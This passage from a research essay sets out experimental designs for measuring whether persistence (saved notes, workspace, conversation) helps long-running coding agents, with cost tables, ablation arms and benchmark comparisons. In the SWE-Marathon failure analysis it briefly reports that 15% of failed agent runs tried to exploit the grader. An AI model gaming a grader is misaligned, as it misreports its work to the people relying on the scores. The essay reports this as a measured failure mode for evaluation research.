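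Atlas is an unusually clean example. Over the sixteen hard tasks in the study, subagents added an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and the probing instruction added 6.7, but the median gains were only 4.9 and 1.3. Five tasks account for all of the instruction's net benefit. The amount of checking also doesn't fully explain the subagents' advantage. In runs with subagents, the agents compared the two programs a median of 17 times, only slightly more than the single agent's 15, so the advantage may have come from what they compared.

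The gap shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol, which works about twice as long before it stops. Subagents added 2.8 points over the sixteen tasks, and the instruction lowered the average by 1.5.

### Making the stopping rule equal

Persistent scaffolds often include something that delays stopping, such as a list of unfinished features or a script that blocks the agent from ending its run. If the single-session agent can stop at any time, the comparison measures the effect of delayed stopping along with any benefit of saved state.

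Experimenters can let both agents stop on their own and report the time and cost, which reflects ordinary use. Or they can keep both agents working until each has used the same budget. The second method works only if both agents receive the same message each time they stop. The message Lyu and colleagues used asked for comparisons on new inputs, so it also instructed the agent to check its work.

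Continuing a run affects models very differently. On atlas, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour at 81.7% and reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it going for four hours. On delta, MiniMax-M3 responded to a plain request to continue by declaring itself done ten times in a row, and its score didn't improve.

Giving both scaffolds the same instruction doesn't guarantee the same amount of checking. In dsh, DeepSeek's open-source scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 57.5% on four hard tasks with the probing instruction and 60.9% without it, in one run each. In Codex, the same instruction had raised its scores on those tasks by 12 to 28 points. An experimenter therefore has to record both what each agent was told and how much it checked.

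### Choosing a budget

Two arms can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal ones by another.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | How much the model wrote, including its reasoning | The cost of rereading a long history |
| Total tokens | All the text the model processed | The lower price of cached input |
| List price | Roughly what a customer would pay | Differences in speed |
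| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | How many agents work at once |
| Number of attempts | How many chances there are for a lucky result | The size of each attempt |

Suppose a continued session and a chain of fresh sessions each work on delta for ten hours and finish with the same score. At the prices Lyu and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 Sol, new input costs $4 per million tokens, cached input $0.40 and output $20.

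| | Continued session | Chain of fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 2 million | 11 million |
| Cached input tokens | 80 million | 20 million |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total tokens | 83 million | 32 million |
| List price | $60 | $72 |

The chain uses less than half as many tokens as the continued session but costs 20% more, because each new session has to read the code again at full price. A limit of 32 million tokens would cut off the continued session after two-fifths of the tokens it needs. A limit of $60 would cut off the chain instead. If the experimenter forgot the discount for cached input, the continued session would appear to cost $348 and the chain $144.

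Cached input can make up most of the token total. In one of Starace's setups, it accounted for 143,000 of the 158,000 tokens recorded for Claude Opus 4.7, while output accounted for only 1,900. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) concludes that the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues with Kimi K2.6, the improved scaffold used fewer tokens than the minimal one but cost more. The minimal scaffold used 60.4 million tokens and cost $24.29, while the improved one used 43.7 million and cost $30.45. The improved scaffold kept rewriting its history, which probably left less of each prompt in the cache.

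The bill can be a poor measure of cost. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) calculates costs from token counts and list prices because caching differed between models and the bills mostly reflected the client's caching settings. Reasoning tokens are also hard to match. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) considered the reported counts unreliable, so they matched the requested budgets instead. In one of their tests, raising the requested budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the counted tokens only from 535 to 1,267.

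For people who run models on their own hardware, cost depends mainly on time. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research center imec, compared three scaffolds on 64 coding tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80 of computing time, while Claude Code and Pi each solved 32 for about $45. Pi read 24% fewer input tokens than Claude Code but took just as long, so it cost about the same.

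Which scaffold does better can even depend on whether time or money is the limit. Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol on solar, the Solidity compiler, with and without subagents. After four hours, the version with subagents led by 85.4% to 73.0%. The single agent took 20 hours to spend the same $181, and by then it was 6.7 points ahead.

### When a gain counts

Two scaffolds can rarely be matched on every measure of resource use, so *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for unequal budgets. The experimenter chooses which resources to compare before seeing the results. A system gets credit for a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of each chosen resource. If a baseline used no more of any chosen resource and did at least as well, the gain is ruled out. Any other result is undetermined.

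By this rule, the subagents' two-point lead over the probing agent on atlas does not show which scaffold is better, because the subagents cost eight times as much. The comparison still needs a single agent that also spends $31.

The number of attempts must also be equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 on models that debate their answers. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate 74.7%. Debate had looked useful only because the baseline had a single attempt. These were short questions, and most long engineering jobs have no simple way to vote, but a scaffold that tries several versions and keeps the best one benefits similarly from extra attempts.

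### Curves of score against cost

A single final score depends on when the experimenter ended the run. Plotting scores against the money spent by each point in the run partly avoids this problem. The experimenter saves the workspace at intervals and runs the hidden tests on each saved version afterwards. The agent never sees these scores.

Lyu and colleagues did this for long GPT-5.6 Sol runs on delta, with these results.

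| Money spent | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| $150 | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| $260 | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| $1,201 | Run ended at $260 | 91.5% |

The curves cross between $100 and $150, so the single agent would score slightly higher in an experiment with a $100 budget. In the final scores, subagents led by 16 points, but they had spent more than four times as much. The fairest comparison is at $260, where subagents led by about nine points, though each setup was run only once.

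Comparing scaffolds at a very small budget can be even more misleading. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, the single agent had reached 67.6% after $3, while the version with subagents was at 0% because it had not yet built a working program. When both ran until they stopped on their own, the single agent scored 76.2% and the version with subagents scored 77.4%.

The end of a curve can also mislead. If a run stops early, its curve stays flat from then on, even if the agent could have improved with more time. A late mistake can also ruin a good run. One delta agent had a program that passed 747 tests, but it then left unresolved merge conflicts in the code, and the final version did not compile. The final version is usually the fair one to score, because that is what a user would receive. Using the hidden tests to pick the best saved version would give the agent help it wouldn't have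 in real use.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, summarize such tradeoffs in one number. They divide a team's gain over a solo agent by its additional cost:

efficiency = (team score − solo score) / (team cost − solo cost).

Across all of ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol teams that delegated only planning gained 3.8 points per additional $100, compared with 1.4 for teams that could delegate every stage. These figures are useful for ranking the teams, but they don't show that teams are a better use of the money than a longer solo run, because the solo agent ended its own runs.

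### Other inputs to match or record

Even controlled experiments can change more than intended. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the minimal scaffold had a context limit of about 200,000 tokens, while the two scaffolds that performed better had limits of 32,000. The smaller limit may have hurt their performance or helped it by keeping the model focused, so the gains can't be attributed to the added checks and retries alone.

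Reasoning effort can change even when nobody changes a setting. For example, Codex's default level changed between Lyu and colleagues' natural-stop runs and their continued runs. Subagents may also run at a different level from the main agent.

Changing a scaffold's tools often changes other features too. When Fan and colleagues replaced their scaffold's file tools with a plain command line, the agent also lost automatic error checks after each edit and a rule that it had to read a file before changing it. They attribute the result to all of these changes together. Fan and colleagues also left out web search, because an agent could use it to find the published fix for a public GitHub issue. imec's agents had web access while working on public coding tasks, so they may have found some of their solutions online.

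An agent that knows its deadline may pace itself. Given a four-hour limit, Opus 5.5 first stopped after 233 to 236 minutes in four of six runs on delta and solar, and it didn't stop early in the other two. Given eight hours, it stopped after 463 and 478 minutes. If only one arm knows the deadline, that arm may work for hours longer than the other for reasons unrelated to memory.

If one scaffold comes with extra instructions, the comparison needs a separate arm that adds only those instructions. On delta, agents with subagents were also told to divide the program into modules and test each one. After four hours, single agents averaged 54.1%, single agents with that instruction averaged 57.6%, and agents with both the instruction and subagents averaged 67.9%. The instruction can therefore explain about a quarter of the 13.8-point lead. Samway and colleagues gave teams and solo agents the same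 guidance.

Agents that are allowed to use subagents don't always use them. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never delegated on delta or solar when they had permission, so their "multi-agent" runs were repeats of the single-agent ones. When agents do delegate, the cost of a run has to include its subagents, which accounted for 67–89% of spending in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on atlas and similar tasks.

Technical faults can change a result by more than the effect under study. One run on skeema, a database tool, scored 62.6% because a time limit in the grading software cut off some tests, and 83.4% after the researchers relaxed the limit. The experimenter should retry or rescore such runs in every arm under one rule, written before the results are known.

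Faults that the scaffold may have caused are harder to handle. One or two agents in Pi repeatedly got stuck until a four-hour limit ended their runs, and imec left those runs out of its figures for Pi. Excluding them gives a fair idea of how Pi would perform if the fault were fixed, but it makes the current version look faster than it is.

Tuning effort is the hardest input to equalize. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, different teams build public scaffolds with different engineering budgets. An experimenter may also spend far more time improving a new scaffold than connecting its competitor. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. After the runs, METR looked for tasks on which the newly added scaffolds did much worse than its own, read the transcripts and corrected scoring faults. This check could only favor the added scaffolds,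 so their failure to outperform METR's own is more convincing.

### If everything is equal, what is left to compare?

A developer could object that this much matching removes the benefits of a persistent scaffold. The scaffold might help because it reminds the agent to test, keeps it from stopping and lets it use a budget that another agent would leave unused. If the experimenter gives the single-session scaffold the same features, the two systems may be nearly the same.

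For someone choosing a product, the objection is right. Each scaffold should keep its own prompts, tools and stopping rule, and both should have the same limits on time and money. If one stops after half an hour, that is part of the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that the scaffold belongs to the deployed agent, but they argue that a comparison has to separate the scaffold's parts if it is meant to credit one of them with the result.

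A researcher can measure each component's effect separately, as Fan and colleagues did with planning, tools and context management. The researcher could start with a plain agent and add the instruction to test, then the longer working time, then the saved notes.

The order in which an experimenter adds two features can change how much of the improvement is attributed to each. Suppose saved notes alone add 2 points, longer working time alone adds 3, and both together add 12. The measured gain from notes is 2 points if they are added before the extra time, but 9 if they are added after it. Testing all four combinations would show that 7 of the 12 points depend on having both.

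### A disclosure checklist

Some differences will remain in any comparison, and readers can judge them only if researchers report them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that covers a scaffold's limits, tools, context, control loop, logs, checks and permissions. The checklist below adapts the card to long runs and adds Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's four resource labels.

| Item | What to report for each arm |
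|---|---|
| Versions | Model, scaffold version, dates of the runs and any changed defaults |
| Saved state | What happens to the conversation, workspace, notes, records and running processes at each break |
| Context | Window size, and when and how the scaffold shortens the history |
| Stopping | Who decides, any message that tells the agent to continue, and what it knows about its deadline or budget |
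| Instructions | Full prompts, including every request to plan or test |
| Reasoning effort | The level for the main agent and for subagents |
| Tools and network | Available tools, automatic checks, internet access and any route to existing solutions |
| Subagents | Whether the agent may use them, how many it started and their share of the cost |
| Resources | Limits and actual use of new input, cached input, output, money, time and attempts, each marked as controlled, approximately matched, measured or unreported |
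| Scores over time | Scores of saved versions against cost and time, and the rule for choosing the final version |
| Faults | Every retry, rerun, exclusion and corrected score, with the rule behind it |
| Tuning | Time and trial runs spent on each scaffold, and whether any test tasks were used |

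## Which experiments isolate the effect of persistence?

Matching budgets and reporting settings make a comparison fair, but they don't ensure that it answers the right question. People who compare scaffolds may be asking any of three questions, each of which needs a different experiment.

| Question | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| What does persistence add to this model? | What survives a break in the run | Model, tools, instructions and budget |
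| Which model is better? | The model | The scaffold, or the effort spent tuning one for each model |
| Which complete system is better? | The whole product | Tasks, graders, and limits on time and money |

A company choosing a coding product only needs to compare complete systems, each on its own defaults. To measure what persistence adds, an experimenter has to use one scaffold and change only what it keeps after a break, much as Fan and colleagues changed single components while keeping the main loop fixed.

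### A ladder of arms

Comparing five versions of one scaffold on the ten-hour delta job can separate the effects of the different parts of persistence. The versions share a model, tools and instructions, and all except version A use the full budget. The scores are invented.

| Arm | How the run proceeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | One session, scored at its natural stop | 55 |
| B | The same session, told to continue until hour ten | 68 |
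| C | Four sessions of two and a half hours in one workspace, losing the conversation and notes at each break | 66 |
| D | The same as C, but the notes survive | 71 |
| E | Four separate attempts of two and a half hours, with a winner chosen by checks the agent can see | 61 |

Subtracting one arm from another estimates the effect of one change.

| Contrast | What it estimates | Result here |
|---|---|---|
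| B − A | The stopping rule | +13 |
| C − B | Dropping the conversation | −2 |
| D − C | The notes | +5 |
| C − E | The kept workspace | +5 |

D, the chain with notes, scores only 3 points higher than B, a single session in which the agent is made to continue. D scores 16 points higher than A, but 13 of those points come from making the agent continue, so comparing only D with A would overstate the effect of persistence.

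### Keeping the steps clean

The difference between B and A takes the least compute to measure, because one run can supply both scores. The experimenter saves the workspace when the agent first declares the task finished, then tells it to continue. The saved copy is scored as arm A and the final version as arm B. This works only if the experimenter hasn't yet told the agent about the budget, because an agent with a deadline instruction like the one Lyu and colleagues used won't stop where it would in ordinary use.

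Clearing the conversation tends to change other things too. In a new session, the agent rereads the task, opens a new shell and may find notes from the old session. The scaffold can remove the first two differences from C minus B by repeating the task text to B's agent and restarting its shell every two and a half hours.

Notes are harder to control. One solution is to ask the agents in B, C and D to write notes shortly before each break, as the scaffold in *Is this machine playing?* does before its hourly resets. The agents save their notes in a folder outside the workspace, and the scaffold deletes that folder in B and C but keeps it in D. Writing notes might help an agent notice unfinished work even if nobody reads them, so all three should spend similar effort on it under this design. The experimenter also has to decide in advance whether code comments, commit messages and README files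 count as notes.

Lyu and colleagues' chain kept its notes, so it corresponds to arm D. It tests the effect of losing the conversation while keeping the notes, but not what the notes contribute.

Even in arm D, the agent may ignore its notes. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), agents with functioning memory tools and repeated guidance to use them wrote at most one note per run. One agent had four relevant notes available but made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the scaffold inserted an index of notes into the conversation, an agent opened all three listed entries within seconds. Arm D should therefore put the notes, or an index of them, in each session's opening message.

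The agent may also not know what to write in its notes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents in artificial worlds with hidden rules. When a rule took several agents to work out, the early ones left out useful observations because they didn't yet know these mattered. Longer notes reduced the loss, but rewording the request for notes did not. The same note-writing agents did far better when they could read the full record. A small value for D minus C could therefore mean the notes were poor, and an extra arm with a searchable transcript would test that.

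### Restarts of the right length

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published equivalent of this ladder, using agents that write control programs for simulated robots. Each agent had one hour per task, or two on the hardest set. It used this time in one of three ways: one long session, three separate attempts each a third as long, or one long session that started with a library of code and written lessons from earlier tasks.

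A validation score picked the best of the three attempts. A separate judge then scored the winner from starting positions that the agent had never seen. The advantage of the agent with the library over the restarts splits exactly into two parts:

library − restarts = (long session − restarts) + (library − long session).

The value of the long session depended on how quickly the model first succeeded. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 21 minutes to first succeed, well within a 40-minute attempt, and the restarts scored 1.6 points higher than the long session. Kimi K3 needed nearly an hour and a half. It submitted a program in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. For Kimi and two other slow models, splitting the time lowered the score by 5 to 24 points.

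The same problem could arise on delta, where one Claude Opus 5.5 run had no program that compiled until minute 65. If attempts last one hour, arm E might score zero every time, which would make keeping the workspace look far more valuable than it is. E's attempts should be as long as C's sessions, and pilot runs should confirm that this is long enough to produce a working program.

Restarts also give E an advantage over C, because they produce four programs to choose from. The experimenter can fix a set of test inputs before any run, then run them through the original program and each candidate, and submit the candidate whose outputs match the original's most closely. The experimenter can apply the same rule to C's saved versions so that both arms have a choice. Comparing the submitted program's score with the average score of E's four attempts shows how much selection improves E's result.

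The *SEAR* experiment uses a library to carry lessons between tasks, but starts every task in a new workspace. No arm clears the conversation halfway through a task and keeps the unfinished code, so the experiment can't estimate C minus B or C minus E.

### Real notes and irrelevant notes

Another arm can test whether the content of the notes matters. It is identical to D, except that each session receives irrelevant notes of the same length and format. For delta, these could be an agent's notes on a different program. If irrelevant notes help as much as real ones, the benefit must come from something other than their content, such as a more structured start to each session.

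*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) used such a control to test a popular set of coding instructions inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper. On 163 programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.2 points lower with the instructions than with irrelevant text of matching length. The instructions therefore missed the threshold the study had set before collecting data, which required a lead of more than 3 points to show a benefit beyond that of the irrelevant text.

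Irrelevant notes can do harm, so an experiment that includes them still needs an arm without notes. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced the entries in an agent's summary with invented ones unrelated to its task. The agent then looked up more information in all 20 repetitions, and made 18% more lookups than an agent with no summary. This test was added after the study's other results were known. For the same reason, *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) calls its irrelevant instructions, which were within 1% of the real ones in length, a control and "not a harmless placebo."

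Suppose delta scores 66 without notes, 62 with irrelevant notes and 71 with real ones. Real notes beat irrelevant ones by 9 points, but a developer choosing between real notes and no notes would gain only 5 points.

### Branching from a saved state

Two complete runs of the same arm can end several points apart, and an early decision can affect everything that follows. Branching removes much of this noise. The experimenter lets one run reach hour five, saves its files and conversation, and makes several copies, which all start with the same code, including its mistakes. Some copies continue unchanged. Others continue without the conversation, and some of those receive either real or irrelevant notes.

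*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) explains the logic using a physics simulator. Two branches share an identical past and differ in one change, so that change must have caused any later difference. This inference works because the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way. A language model's output varies, so even two unchanged copies of a delta run will diverge, and each condition needs several copies.

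Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of 6 points between original runs and a further 3 points between copies of one run. The difference between two separate runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × (6² + 3²)), or about 9.5 points. Between two copies of one run, it is √(2 × 3²), or about 4.2 points. More copies make the estimate for that run more precise, but testing whether the effect is general requires more original runs. Tan and colleagues' three repeats from each saved state were copies in this sense.

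Copying an agent's saved state takes little time or storage. *RippleCP* (2026), which used branching to measure when coding agents benefit from a checkpoint, restored a saved state in about ten seconds on average, and the compressed files took up about 14 megabytes. The checkpoints held the workspace and transcript but not running processes. The researchers couldn't fix the model's random choices, so a single pair of branches could favor either side by chance. They repeated unstable cases and kept contrary results.

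A faulty restore can spoil the comparison, as when Lyu and colleagues' first handovers left out a saved copy of the original program. *RESCUE* (2026), a robotics study, guards against this by turning off randomness and checking that a restored run repeats the original exactly. An experimenter usually can't get exact repeats from a commercial language model, but can check that the restored delta program compiles and passes the same tests as before. The continued copies should go through the same save and restore as the others, so that a lost shell or background process affects every branch equally.

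### When to branch

The effect of clearing the conversation depends on when the experiment branches the run, because the agent does different work at different stages. In Lyu and colleagues' 20-hour run on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent's program matched the original on all 34 supplied examples by hour six. The agent then began inventing its own test cases. Fixes for these cases made up 79% of its rounds of editing and testing in the last six hours, up from 0.3% in the first six. The average gain per round fell from 0.69 hidden tests in the first six hours to 0.006 in the last six.

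Clearing that conversation in hour three would have interrupted productive work, but by hour fifteen there was much less of it to interrupt. Compaction didn't end the pattern, because each of the session's 15 summaries pointed the agent back to the invented case it was working on.

Lyu and colleagues branched their runs only after progress had slowed, when the GPT-5.6 Sol runs had gained 1.0 to 2.4 points in the previous three hours. An experimenter evaluating a scaffold that clears the conversation on a schedule should fix the branch times before the run, perhaps at hours two, five and eight, and report the results for each branch time separately.

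Branching misses effects that build up before the break. An agent that expects regular resets may document its work from the start, while the agent in a branched run has no reason to. Complete runs of B, C and D include these effects, so the two methods complement each other.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Persistence may help one model more than another. To measure this, an experimenter has to run every model in every scaffold. Suppose two models get these scores:

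| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Gain from scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Model Y | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Leader | Y by 10 | X by 3 | |

Scaffold 2 adds an average of (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5 points, which describes neither model well. The difference between the two gains, 15 − 2 = 13 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. X trails by 10 points in scaffold 1, so it leads in scaffold 2 if the interaction in its favor is more than 10 points.

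If scaffold 1 is arm B and scaffold 2 is arm D, the 13 points are the extra benefit that X gets from clearing its conversation and keeping notes. If the scaffolds are two commercial products instead, the 13 points could come from any difference between the products. *No Reset* avoids this problem by giving each model the same tasks with and without a reset between tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend running at least two models on each of at least two scaffolds, with the same task order, environment, grading and stopping rules throughout. They also recommend counting how often the ranking of two models reverses when the scaffold changes. In their own experiment with three models and three scaffolds, the ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons.

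This count is less dramatic than it sounds, because two models that change places at all across three scaffolds must do so in exactly two of the three scaffold pairs. With three pairs of models, the highest possible count is therefore six. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6's one-attempt lead over GPT-5.4.

An interaction can also depend on whether success is measured in percentage points or odds. Going from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both gains of 5 points, but the first multiplies the odds of success by 1.2 and the second by 2.1. Starace analyzed scaffold effects using odds and found that they differed between models. The result held with all three of his methods for handling runs with technical errors.

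An experimenter can cross two parts of one scaffold in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, clearing the conversation raised the average score in Cai and colleagues' experiment by 0.10 in a single run and by 0.14 in a run that also branched. The interaction was 0.04, so the effects of the two methods were mostly additive. The ladder could use a similar grid of conversation and notes. B, C and D already fill three of the four cells, leaving only a continued session that keeps its notes. If that arm scored 69, notes would add 1 point for an agent with its conversation and 5 points for one without it.

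As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, an ablation measures a component's effect only in the configuration it was removed from. Fan and colleagues tested their stored task plan only with the largest context window and the full set of context-management methods. The plan might help more when the history overflows the context window, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

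### A locked scaffold or the best one for each model

Which model is better in the invented grid depends on the rule for choosing scaffolds. Y wins by 10 points if every model must use scaffold 1, but X wins by 3 points if each model may use its better scaffold.

A locked scaffold makes models simpler and less expensive to compare. Every model gets the same tools, instructions and memory, and no developer can pick a scaffold that favors its own product. Researchers can also add new models later without repeating the tuning for old ones. But the result applies only to that scaffold. A model may do badly because it handles one tool poorly, or because the designers developed the scaffold with a competing model.

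The argument for tuning is that serious users adapt a scaffold to their model, so the best scores come closer to what each model can do in practice. But it is hard to tune every model's scaffold with equal effort. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon study and did less for the rest. A fair comparison would give each model the same number of trial runs, budget and engineering time.

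Tuning also requires a separate set of tasks. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good for a model, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 3.5 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen scaffold on tasks that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

A study of persistence should use the same model, tools and general instructions in every arm, but tune the settings that only some arms have. Poorly timed compaction would handicap arm B, and overly frequent resets would handicap arms C and D. The experimenter should therefore tune each arm's timing and format separately, with the same number of trial runs for each, and freeze these settings before the test.

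### A protocol for a ten-hour task

The following plan combines the ladder with branching. It assumes the main question is whether a chain with notes (D) beats a continued session (B), so the main contrast is D minus B.

1. Publish the plan before the first test run. It should state the main contrast, the smallest difference that would matter in practice (3 points, for example), all prompts and budgets, and the rules for technical faults.
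2. Tune each arm on separate tasks with equal effort, then freeze the settings.
3. Run a short pilot and compare the prompts, tools and files that each arm actually receives. Starace's published plan promised the same tools in every scaffold, but one scaffold ran with its own default set. Restarts also need a clean home directory, because Codex can extract memories from past sessions.
4. For each task, schedule all arms in the same period and assign them to time slots and machines at random. Commercial models and default settings change, and a study that runs one arm in May and another in June can't separate those changes from persistence.
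5. Give every arm except A ten hours under one spending limit. Whenever an agent stops early, send it the same message, and save the workspace every ten minutes.
6. Don't use hidden scores to decide when a run ends. To save money, Lyu and colleagues stopped runs after eight hours if the score had barely risen in the last two. The rule ended a run on solar at 8.4 hours, when its score was rising again.
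7. Copy several B runs at hours two, five and eight. Let some copies continue, and clear the conversation in others, with and without notes.
8. Score the final versions with an automatic grader that doesn't know which arm produced them. Apply one rule to every crash and grading fault, and report how the results change if the failed runs count as zeros.
9. Check the logs to see whether agents in D read their notes and whether agents in C found any that the scaffold had missed. Keep every run in the main analysis, including D runs in which the agent ignored its notes. Leaving those out would compare the more careful runs in D with all the runs in C.

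A ten-hour run with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost roughly $130 to $180, judging by Lyu and colleagues' extended runs on delta. Running B, C, D, E and the arm with irrelevant notes three times each would cost about $2,000 to $2,700 for one task, not counting any branches.

The published plan should also specify which results would count against persistence. The intervals below are at the 95% level, and 3 points is the smallest difference that matters.

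| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the workspace helps | The interval for C − E lies entirely below +3 |
| Keeping notes helps | The interval for D − C lies entirely below +3 |
| The notes help because of their content | The interval for D minus the arm with irrelevant notes lies entirely below +3 |
| Keeping the conversation helps | The interval for B − C lies entirely below +3 |
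| A chain with notes beats a continued session | The interval for D − B lies entirely below +3, however large D − A is |

An interval from −4 to +9 would be inconclusive because it includes both a harmful effect and a valuable one. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, but its data could exclude only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. Agents in that study mostly failed because they couldn't implement the solution, not because they lacked facts about the repository. If D minus C is near zero, the reasons agents failed would need to be checked too, because notes can't help much on a task where the agent already has the information it needs.

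## Which tasks, graders and sample sizes does a fair test need?

Persistence helps little on tasks that fit in one session, so test tasks must be long enough to fill the context window or reach a scheduled reset.

The tasks must also be ones that agents solve only some of the time. Suppose agents in every arm always solve eight of 20 tasks and never solve another seven. Notes that raise success by 20 percentage points on the remaining five tasks then raise the average by only 5 points. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks whose maintainers drop a task once all the latest models solve it in five runs out of five. An experimenter could also drop tasks that agents never solve, but should base the choice on pilot runs in every arm. Choosing tasks that only the continued session had failed would favor the chain, because some of those failures were bad luck.

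### Four benchmarks with long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains projects that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has shorter jobs, each divided into graded parts. Of the four benchmarks, the September 2026 version of FrontierSWE, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, has the longest time limit, and ProgramBench has the most tasks.

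| Benchmark | Tasks | Time limit | Score for one run | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 2 to 10 hours | Pass or fail | Makers' own and a shared one |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 90 minutes | Credit for each part | One shared scaffold for 16 of 17 models |
| ProgramBench | 200 | 6 hours | Share of hidden tests passed | mini-SWE-agent |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 20 hours | 0 to 100% | Its own minimal scaffold |

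Token totals make these tasks look longer than they are, because every call sends the history again. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench averaged 9.8 million tokens over 239 steps, or about 41,000 tokens per step. If the history grew steadily, the last step would hold about 82,000 tokens, which fits easily in most current context windows. To study compaction or resets on this benchmark, an experimenter would have to impose a smaller window or schedule them.

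The same check matters for SWE-Marathon, where the average run used 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. But the median run of GPT-5.5 in the shared scaffold processed 400,000 tokens in total, so at least half of those runs can't have filled the model's one-million-token context window.

ProgramBench runs can also be short if the agent decides when to stop. In the original tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per task. To get long runs, an experimenter has to keep the agent working, as in the 20-hour delta run that needed 15 summaries, and lift the benchmark's limits of six hours and 1,000 steps.

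The latest scores leave room for improvement, though how much depends on the measure. In October 2026, the best model on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of tasks and full credit on 19.6%. On ProgramBench, none of nine models fully solved a task in May, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since passed an average of 76% of the hidden tests on a random sample of 30 tasks. Mercor (2026) reported a mean pass rate of 74% for the same model in August on SWE-Marathon-Ext, a set of twelve tasks based on products such as Figma and Shopify. These tasks differ from the 20 in the original SWE-Marathon, so the figure doesn't show how far scores on that benchmark have risen.

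For a ten-hour comparison of persistence, ProgramBench (Yang et al.) and FrontierSWE seem the better choices, since both have graded scores and enough tasks that an experimenter can leave out unsuitable ones. ProgramBench tasks also tend to be easy or hard for the same reasons whichever model attempts them. Models do well on small tools such as fzf and badly on FFmpeg, a large video program. ProgramBench's per-task results for 12 models are public, so an experimenter can use them to make a first selection of tasks.

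### SWE-Marathon in detail

Desai and colleagues tested 13 pairs of scaffold and model. Six used the model maker's own scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, and seven used Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold that works with any model. Every pair attempted all 20 tasks five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, every pair solved fewer than 30% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did best, solving 26% according to a summary by the software company ZenML.

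Four models ran in both kinds of scaffold, but comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and one million in Terminus 2. It also used a median of 4.8 million tokens per run in Codex, twelve times as many as in Terminus 2. Any difference in its scores could come from the context window, the number of tokens used, the instructions or the way each scaffold shortens the history.

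Terminus 2 summarized its history in 71 of the runs that received a score, out of 700 runs in total. None of the 71 passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If both groups had the same chance of success, a gap this large would occur about once in 700 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But difficult tasks produce long runs, and long runs need summaries, so we can't tell from these figures whether summarizing did any harm.

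GPT-5.5 also read 746 of the failed runs to find out why they had failed. The researchers set aside 141 runs that had crashed before the agent took a single step and 79 with too little evidence. The rest had these main causes:

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted code that didn't work | 219 | 42% |
| It ran out of time | 165 | 31% |
| It tried to exploit the grader | 81 | 15% |
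| It stopped too early | 40 | 8% |
| Its own checks missed the fault | 21 | 4% |

The table gives each run only one main cause, which hides some overlap. For example, an agent that submitted broken code with hours left also stopped too early, but its run is counted only in the first row. GPT-5.5 found some weakness in how the agent had tested its work in 524 of the 526 runs, so that label doesn't help much in explaining the failures. The runs also cover only half of the tasks and include no product clones. Still, the pattern agrees with the ProgramBench evidence that better testing could improve many runs, whatever the scaffold remembers.

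### Giving credit for partial progress

In one SWE-Marathon run, Opus 4.7 scored zero after submitting a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. An agent that wrote nothing would have scored the same, so pass-or-fail grading could miss a large benefit of saved work.

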